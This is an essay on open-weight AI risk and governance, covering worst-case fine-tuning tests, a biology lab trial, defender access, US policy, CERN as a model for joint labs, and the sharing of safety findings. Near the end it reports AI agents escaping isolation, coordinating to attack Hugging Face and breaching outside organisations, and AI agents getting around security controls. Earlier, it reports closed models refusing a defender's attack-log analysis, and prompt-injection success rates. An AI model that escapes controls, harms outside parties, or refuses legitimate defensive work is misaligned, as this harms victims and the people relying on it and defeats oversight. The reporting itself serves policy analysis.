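Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained them on tasks related to creating biological threats and let them browse the web. For hacking, it used contests that involve breaking into a practice system. It then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

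The altered gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. The altered model was only slightly better than other open models in biology, and OpenAI went ahead with releasing gpt-oss.

OpenAI's 2025 worst-case test is more useful for an open model than measuring how often the original version refuses, because a determined attacker would use a modified version. Its weakness is that OpenAI chose the tests, the comparison models and the acceptable level of risk. Attackers can also combine the same weights with better tools later, so the risk may come to exceed the worst case measured in 2025.

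Özcan and colleagues add that when developers compare each release with existing models, the baseline keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Each such release makes the next one look less dangerous.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on dangerous biology, and their models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such material. That was more than ten times what models could resist with earlier methods, which try to add safeguards after training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

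These results are encouraging, but the models were small, and a much larger one might infer the missing facts from what it does know. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model can be a good programming assistant without knowing much about dangerous pathogens, but repairing security flaws takes much the same knowledge as exploiting them.

### A trial with 153 laboratory novices

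A model can answer biology exam questions and still be of little help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks representing the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

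| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success somewhat less likely, to 2.62 times.

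The internet group provided the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing from earlier studies. The result counts against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virus makers. But only nine people finished the whole sequence, so the main comparison is weak. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time.

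The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. It did not compare open models with closed ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the finding needs checking before anyone uses it to judge a current release.

### Early access for defenders

A developer whose model is very good at finding software flaws can apply coordinated disclosure to the model itself. The developer first gives access to people who maintain important software, so that they can repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

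In April 2026, Anthropic strictly limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, warning that the model was adept at finding vulnerabilities (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model for defensive work to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

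For some unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can use it to confirm that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash. Anthropic said it would publish the full reports within 135 days of telling the software's makers. Gregory Breit's committee had offered physicists something similar in 1940 when it recorded the dates of papers it withheld.

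In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level of its cyber risk scale, which covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The version OpenAI sells to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers can use the full capabilities, and OpenAI plans to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

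These arrangements differ from ordinary disclosure because nobody has set a date for releasing the model itself. The defenders' advantage ends when somebody publishes an open model that finds flaws equally well. If that takes four to eight months, large websites can install most patches in time. Many smaller users probably can't, just as many were slow to patch Heartbleed. Maintainers also now have far more reports to handle.

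The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can easily prove it is one, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not know whom to ask for access. A security company that lost access without explanation during an attack would have a more urgent complaint than GISAID's users did.

### Hugging Face's use of open models

Supporters of open weights cite Hugging Face's response to an attack on the company in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the logs of the attackers' actions. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

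The episode is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders, since an analyst studying an attack has to discuss many of the same things as an attacker. Hugging Face also needed help too urgently to wait for a company to vet it. But this is one second-hand account, and closed-model developers could avoid the problem by approving security teams in advance. The models Hugging Face needed already existed, so the case supports keeping capable open models available more than it supports publishing the weights of a model like Astra.

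Defenders who run open models also take on some risk. Attackers can hide instructions in material that an AI reads, and attack logs are an obvious place to put them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which up to 15 such attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Those were the lowest and highest rates, but Gray Swan also found that open models were generally easier to manipulate.

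### The open letter of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 that month, and reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open models, turned the research dispute into a political one. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban justified on safety grounds.

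The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. In their view, open models let many teams find weaknesses and build safeguards, while a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, and asked governments to give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

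The comparison between open model weights and open-source software is weaker than it sounds, because weights are much harder to read than code. The argument that releasing weights helps defenders is stronger, but it depends on defenders being able to act on what a model finds as quickly as attackers can. That may be true of a cloud company but not of a hospital with old equipment.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open models widen access and give customers more control, but he thought powerful ones were at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. For example, he said, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while making and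 distributing a vaccine could take years.

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stop large-scale distillation of American models
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

He wanted the tests to settle whether open models pose an extra risk, and acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminal misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones responsible.

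The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic, which face cheaper Chinese competition, were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic's reported lobbying may not contradict its public statement, because limits on chips and distillation fall short of a ban.

Opponents of mandatory testing worry about delay and government control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, compared a testing agency to the offices that issue American driving licences, and expected models to wait in long queues while China ignored the rules (Fortune, 2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly argues that restrictions on open models are, for now, a greater danger than the models themselves.

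Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting, although its author doubts that open weights can last. He expects criminals to cause some expensive hacks first, after which governments will act quickly. He also expects AI to make biological attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly so, which would give a similar warning. But he admits these attacks are so rare that models might improve a great deal before anyone attempts one. His plan therefore depends on the first serious attack being small, which nobody can guarantee. Governments would also be acting after the weights were already on thousands of computers.

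### What the American government did

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies let the government examine their most advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, American or Chinese. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the programme applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which the government can examine up to 30 days before release. Exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply, and CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) described the exclusion as holding "at least for now".

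The government thus asked to test closed models but exempted open ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release. This makes sense only while open models remain well behind closed ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach by arguing that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times.

Congress focused on where models come from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were not yet law in mid-October. H.R. 10670 would stop federal agencies from using models from certain foreign developers, or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, including retrained and renamed versions.

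In November, two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that in August 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren found the committees' report vague about the security risks and thought its best idea was to support American alternatives. The committees' chairs also wanted to bar government contractors from using the Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported that the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A White House official said on 24 November that the administration strongly supported open-weight models.

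These measures might protect government systems from a badly made or deliberately compromised model, but they would do little about a criminal who downloads the same model at home. Chip controls act earlier, before anyone has weights to publish. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports a temporary rule of November 2026 that requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The rule is meant to stop China and others from renting such chips in third countries. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

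### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

In December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, set limits on its releases. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assess each model separately for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will test models it may release with its website's safeguards turned off, since people who download them won't have those protections.

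| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Release allowed |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At the frontier | Documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

This is close to a marginal-risk test. A model weaker than one already available adds little danger, so DeepSeek can release it freely. The difficulty is that each new release can raise the standard for the next. If ten releases in a row were each 5 percent more capable than the last, none would look like a large step, but the final model would be 63 percent more capable than the one before the series began:

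1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Fixed red lines would limit this drift, because they do not rise with the competition. DeepSeek's policy includes such lines, and the company recently commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models. But DeepSeek still makes the decision itself. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will enforce the policy through a committee of at least seven people from its management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

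## CERN, joint AI laboratories and the sharing of safety findings

Some researchers want governments to build frontier AI in a jointly owned laboratory, usually modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founders won agreement partly by choosing a field with little commercial or military value, whereas frontier AI has a great deal of both. Rival companies and governments have been more willing to share narrower things, such as tests of one another's models and accounts of what went wrong.

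### How twelve countries came to share an accelerator

After the Second World War, European physicists could not match American equipment, and many of the best were leaving for the United States. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO to support regional research centres. *CERN's early history revisited* (Schopper, 2005) points out that Rabi was largely summarising earlier European plans. In an informal essay on the founding, Seifert gives most of the credit for winning over governments to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had avoided fission research during the war.

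In July 1953, twelve countries, including France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and communist Yugoslavia, signed the treaty to create CERN, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960). The members would build two accelerators, machines that drive protons to very high energies so that physicists can study their collisions with other particles. Each member would pay in proportion to its average national income over three years, up to a quarter of the total. At first Britain and France each owed 23.84 percent, West Germany 17.70 percent and Greece 0.97 percent.

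Each CERN member had one vote, so Greece's vote counted as much as Britain's. A country that fell about two years behind on its payments could lose its vote, and no member could give notice to leave during the first seven years. The laboratory could therefore plan a machine that would take years to build.

The treaty took effect only when at least seven countries had ratified it, including Switzerland as the host, and together they had to owe at least 75 percent of the contributions. Without France and West Germany, the other ten could not reach that figure:

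100 − 23.84 − 17.70 = 58.46 percent

CERN officially began on 29 September 1954, after France and Germany had ratified its convention, according to CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*. Louis de Broglie had proposed a European laboratory nearly five years earlier.

Under the treaty, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them available. Members also agreed to exchange scientific information, but any government could withhold whatever it thought would harm its security. CERN's openness therefore covered the laboratory's own work but not national secrets. Its scientists have since gone beyond what the treaty requires. The Wilson Center's *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* describes open-access papers from CERN's largest accelerator, a public data archive and a licence for sharing hardware designs.

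### Why the founders left out a reactor

No European country was willing to pay for the world's largest accelerator by itself. The choice of field helps explain why governments also trusted one another with nuclear physics less than ten years after Hiroshima. According to Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), by a historian of the laboratory, the founders knew research on nuclear energy was too sensitive, so they chose particle physics because it was expensive and had little or no direct military use.

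Some French planners wanted a reactor as well. The historian John Krige reports in Physics Today (2004) that Rabi strongly opposed this. Rabi expected each government to put its own atomic industry, and its private dealings with Washington, ahead of a shared reactor. Allied rules also still barred West Germans from building reactors. In a later exchange, Krige adds that a laboratory with a reactor would have had to exclude West Germany, whose return to European science was one of Rabi's main aims.

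The American government had its own reasons to help. President Truman had just backed work on the hydrogen bomb, which drew American physicists away from basic research, but Americans could still use discoveries made openly in Europe. A laboratory without secrets would also let American scientists learn what their European and Soviet colleagues could do. An official report of 1950 recommended scientific exchanges partly for that purpose, though Krige concedes that this may sound conspiratorial.

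Smaller members needed a different reason to stay, because some of them had hardly any physicists who could use the machine. From the early 1960s CERN trained research groups in those countries and lent them instruments. This gave the countries more in return for their contributions and provided CERN with more people to analyse its experiments.

Most of these reasons would not apply to a frontier AI laboratory. Its main product would be valuable to companies and armies from the start, much as a reactor would have been in 1954. The comparison works better for narrower projects, such as models for physics or shared AI safety research, which members could publish without giving up much.

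### Proposals for a public or multinational AI laboratory

The Human Genome Project is the other popular model. In *An AI for humanity*, Goodson (2023) asked the European Commission to help fund an open AI model that anyone could use, and compared OpenAI with Celera. He wrote that the genome project adopted daily release to stop Celera's patents, but scientists had agreed to daily release in the Bermuda Principles two years before Celera existed. Lilian Coral makes a similar case in Stanford Social Innovation Review, where she calls for governments, universities and companies to build a public language model and to set aside money for research on ethics and law, as the genome project did.

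Coral describes Celera as a complementary part of the genome effort, although it was a rival. She acknowledges that AI, unlike a genome, has no natural endpoint. Both writers cite economic gains of hundreds of billions of dollars from a public investment of about $4 billion. Such estimates count the activity of a whole industry, part of which would probably have existed without the project.

In September 2026 the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos proposed a publicly funded frontier AI system for scientists in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026). Researchers would have free basic access and would apply for larger amounts of computing. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using a model that nobody outside the company could buy. Koukoulopoulos worries that only researchers with ties to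 AI companies will get the best tools, and that unpublished ideas typed into a company's system could end up in somebody else's results. He sees the European Union and Canada as natural partners because they are already moving closer together and spending public money on AI.

One of his examples is Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record on the gaps between prime numbers. Other people used AI to beat her result within days. Public access would give young mathematicians the same tools, but it would solve only part of the problem he describes, because more people could then overtake one another this quickly.

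Max Reddel and Bálint Pataki, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, call for a more ambitious project in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, criticising earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science. The think tank's detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, describes an institution that would research how to make general-purpose AI reliable and then build advanced systems. Universities and companies would take part in open programmes, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work and guard the model weights. The first members would be European Union countries, their close economic partners, and trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

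Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, address mid-sized economies more generally. By their count, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them or have to accept bad terms, while one that avoids them could fall behind. They argue that mid-sized economies could build competitive models by pooling their chips, researchers and specialised data.

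Other proposals would involve much more secrecy. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a highly secure Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead recommends a partnership of governments and companies from allied countries, led by the United States.

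| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Openness and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodson; Coral | A public model modelled on the genome project | International, with public funding | Open model |
| Koukoulopoulos | Frontier AI for researchers | European Union and Canada to begin with | Wide access, with researchers' data kept private |
| Centre for Future Generations | Reliable general-purpose AI | Europe and trusted partners | Some open programmes, with secure teams for sensitive work |
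| Martinet and colleagues | Less dependence on the US and China | Mid-sized economies | Chips and data pooled among members |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Safe development of the most advanced AI | Countries that sign a treaty | Closed, with a ban on rival projects |

These proposals use CERN's name or prestige more than they follow its rules. Only the open projects would publish their main product, and the Multinational AGI Consortium is more like the Baruch Plan for controlling nuclear weapons than a physics laboratory.

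### What has money in 2026

None of the joint frontier laboratories in the table exists. The European Commission has funded smaller projects and sometimes compared them with CERN. Its best-known research project is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which supports scientists who use or develop AI. In its October 2025 strategy, the Commission set aside €58 million for training and research networks under a RAISE pilot and €600 million to give scientists more computing power. The Centre for Future Generations thought RAISE could grow into the research arm of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it well.

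Governments have promised much more money for computers. Koukoulopoulos cites C$2 billion from Canada over five years and a European call for up to seven very large computing centres with as much as €10 billion of public money. These centres would supply chips but would not by themselves bring together a team to train one shared model.

Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, object to calling the Commission's programmes a CERN for AI. They are on the board of CAIRNE, an association of European AI laboratories. They think CERN succeeded because a treaty gave it steady public money and independence, and because it gathered people and equipment in one place. The Commission's programmes instead spread grants across many institutions for a few years at a time.

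CERN itself has begun a more modest AI project. On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model". They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions so that one model can do work, such as identifying particles from detector signals, that now takes a chain of specialised programs. CERN's chief information officer said the results should be shared and should serve the whole physics community. The announcement mentions no budget or staff, and a statement of intent is not yet a contract. But the project has a clear scientific use and little military value, so it fits the original CERN model better than a general-purpose laboratory would.

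### Cost, speed, spies and power

The Centre for Future Generations puts the cost of its laboratory at €30–35 billion for the first three years. If governments paid the full €35 billion under CERN's original cap, the largest contributor would owe at most €8.75 billion. European governments could afford that, but the total would be small next to what the largest American technology companies are spending. The think tank replies that DeepSeek built strong models with comparatively few resources and that new methods might matter more than size. Martinet and colleagues expect pooled computers to be enough for a frontier model within a few years, but they say keeping up would probably take significantly more money.

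A joint AI laboratory could also be out of date before it opened. CERN took nearly five years to set up, and BLOOM, the public language model trained in France, fell behind within a year. To save time, the Centre for Future Generations would avoid a new treaty by using a type of public partnership that European Union law already allows. The laboratory would start sooner but be less independent of the Commission, and Hoos and Irgens consider independence essential. Nobody has shown how to set up a laboratory quickly and still give it the stability that a treaty provides.

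Espionage would be a harder problem for a joint AI laboratory than it was for CERN, which published its results. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to Moscow from inside Los Alamos, and such a laboratory would employ people from many countries to work with model weights that fit on a few disks. The Centre for Future Generations suggests tiers of membership, in which only the most trusted countries would have access to sensitive technology. This would reduce the risk but create the kind of second-class membership that CERN largely avoided. Private laboratories face spies too, so a joint laboratory's security should be compared with theirs rather than with perfect secrecy.

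People disagree most about whether a joint AI laboratory would concentrate power. Supporters point out that a few companies already control frontier AI and that a public laboratory would answer to elected governments. But if it were the only laboratory allowed to build advanced AI, whoever controlled it would have more power than any company has today. Giving each country one vote, as CERN does, would limit the largest funder's control, though that funder might then refuse to pay. Without a monopoly, the laboratory would be one more competitor, which could make the race closer. As Bostrom argued about openness, a closer race leaves the leader less time for safety.

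### Safety findings that competitors share

AI companies lose less by sharing safety warnings than by sharing their models. A method of tricking one company's model often works on others, and a serious accident at one company could bring new regulation for all of them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists incident reports, test methods and computing power for safety research among the things companies could share.

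The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Only members receive this information. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies share even their most embarrassing findings.

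OpenAI and Anthropic went further in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August. Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while two OpenAI models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with harmful requests. The companies shared access and findings but not weights, and both had to agree to take part. Also in August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models for breaking Anthropic's terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

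American competition law may discourage such projects. If rivals agree to delay a product, a court could treat that as an illegal agreement to limit supply. In 2024, the government withdrew its official guidelines on when competitors could work together. Felstead wants Congress or regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. He argues that the fear of a lawsuit may stop companies from cooperating even if they would win in court.

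A network of government testing bodies from several countries has also run joint tests of models, including some of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Its members share methods and results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the network recently changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Developers have separately made joint commitments on testing models and deciding when to release them, but these are voluntary.

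### Incident reports and outside investigators in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to unusually detailed public reports. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their own findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

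Any developer could read these reports and check its own tests for the same weakness. Anthropic has also reported accidents. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It reported a fourth case in September.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Neither law requires companies to publish a full account or invite outside investigators, so the public reports on the Hugging Face attack depended largely on OpenAI's cooperation.

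That dependence is a common weakness of outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors who see private information usually work under individual contracts, and that the developer can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the methods to do that.

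### Calls to slow down

"We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, ANI reported. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

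Embedded evaluators could see problems before a company decides whether to disclose them. How much the public learns will depend on the evaluators' contracts, including whether they can publish without permission and whether the company can send them away. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose who pays them and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. Amodei's and Altman's promises are voluntary, as is the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

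An agreement on pace is harder to reach than an agreement on evaluators, because a company that slows down could lose customers to one that doesn't. It is also the kind of cooperation competition law is most likely to prevent. So far companies have mostly slowed down alone and after accidents. OpenAI, for example, paused the training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents got around security controls. Such pauses show that a leading company can stop for a time, but not that its rivals would stop too.

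The United States and China made a smaller commitment that month. After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced an ongoing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the two sides used different names for the talks. The channel lets the governments warn each other, but neither can force the other to report an accident or let inspectors in.

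A government that isn't warned about an AI incident may never learn that it happened. The first Soviet bomb test left traces that American detectors could pick up, but an AI system that escapes its controls inside a closed laboratory leaves no such traces. The Hugging Face attack became public because it had a victim outside the company, and that victim disclosed it first.
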